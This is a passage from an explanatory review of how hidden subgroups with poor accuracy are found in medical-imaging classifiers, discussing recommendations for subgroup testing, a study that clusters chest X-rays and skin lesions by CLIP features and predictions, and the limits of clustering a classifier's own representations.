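The search for hidden stratification usually starts with recorded information about patients. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises developers to test each relevant subset separately, for example by patient group or scanner, and notes that such results matter for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. But *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that failures do not always follow the recorded categories. Methods that train a model to do better on its worst group also usually assume that someone can define the groups.

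In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) searched for groups of images without using recorded attributes or class labels. They described each image by its CLIP representation and the classifier's prediction, then divided the images into 15 clusters. In a controlled test, they added artificial hospital tags to chest X-rays to mislead the classifier, and the clusters revealed the resulting differences in accuracy. On unaltered chest X-rays, where the task was to detect an enlarged heart, the classifier was right about 90% of the time in most clusters but less than 60% of the time in the worst ones. None of the groups they compared by recorded attributes, including age and sex, had accuracy that low.

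Their most extreme result is a cluster of 738 skin lesions, of which the classifier got only 5% right. Only 17 of these lesions were malignant, so the classifier must have called about 95% of the 721 benign ones malignant. The predictions had a large weight in the clustering, so false alarms could easily be grouped together, and the low accuracy doesn't establish that a shared visual feature caused the errors. Bissoto and colleagues did find that the skin clusters matched visible features such as the colour and size of the lesions, so the groups are not arbitrary.

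Clusters made with CLIP also give little information about how the classifier itself represents the images. However, *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes a paradox in clustering a classifier's own representations, since training encourages a network to ignore variation that is irrelevant to the label, such as differences in how a machine took the image. If such a difference still affects accuracy, the last layer must contain some trace of it, but the trace may be too small for a clustering algorithm to detect. An outside model may preserve the difference more clearly, but it may also divide the images by features that the classifier never uses.
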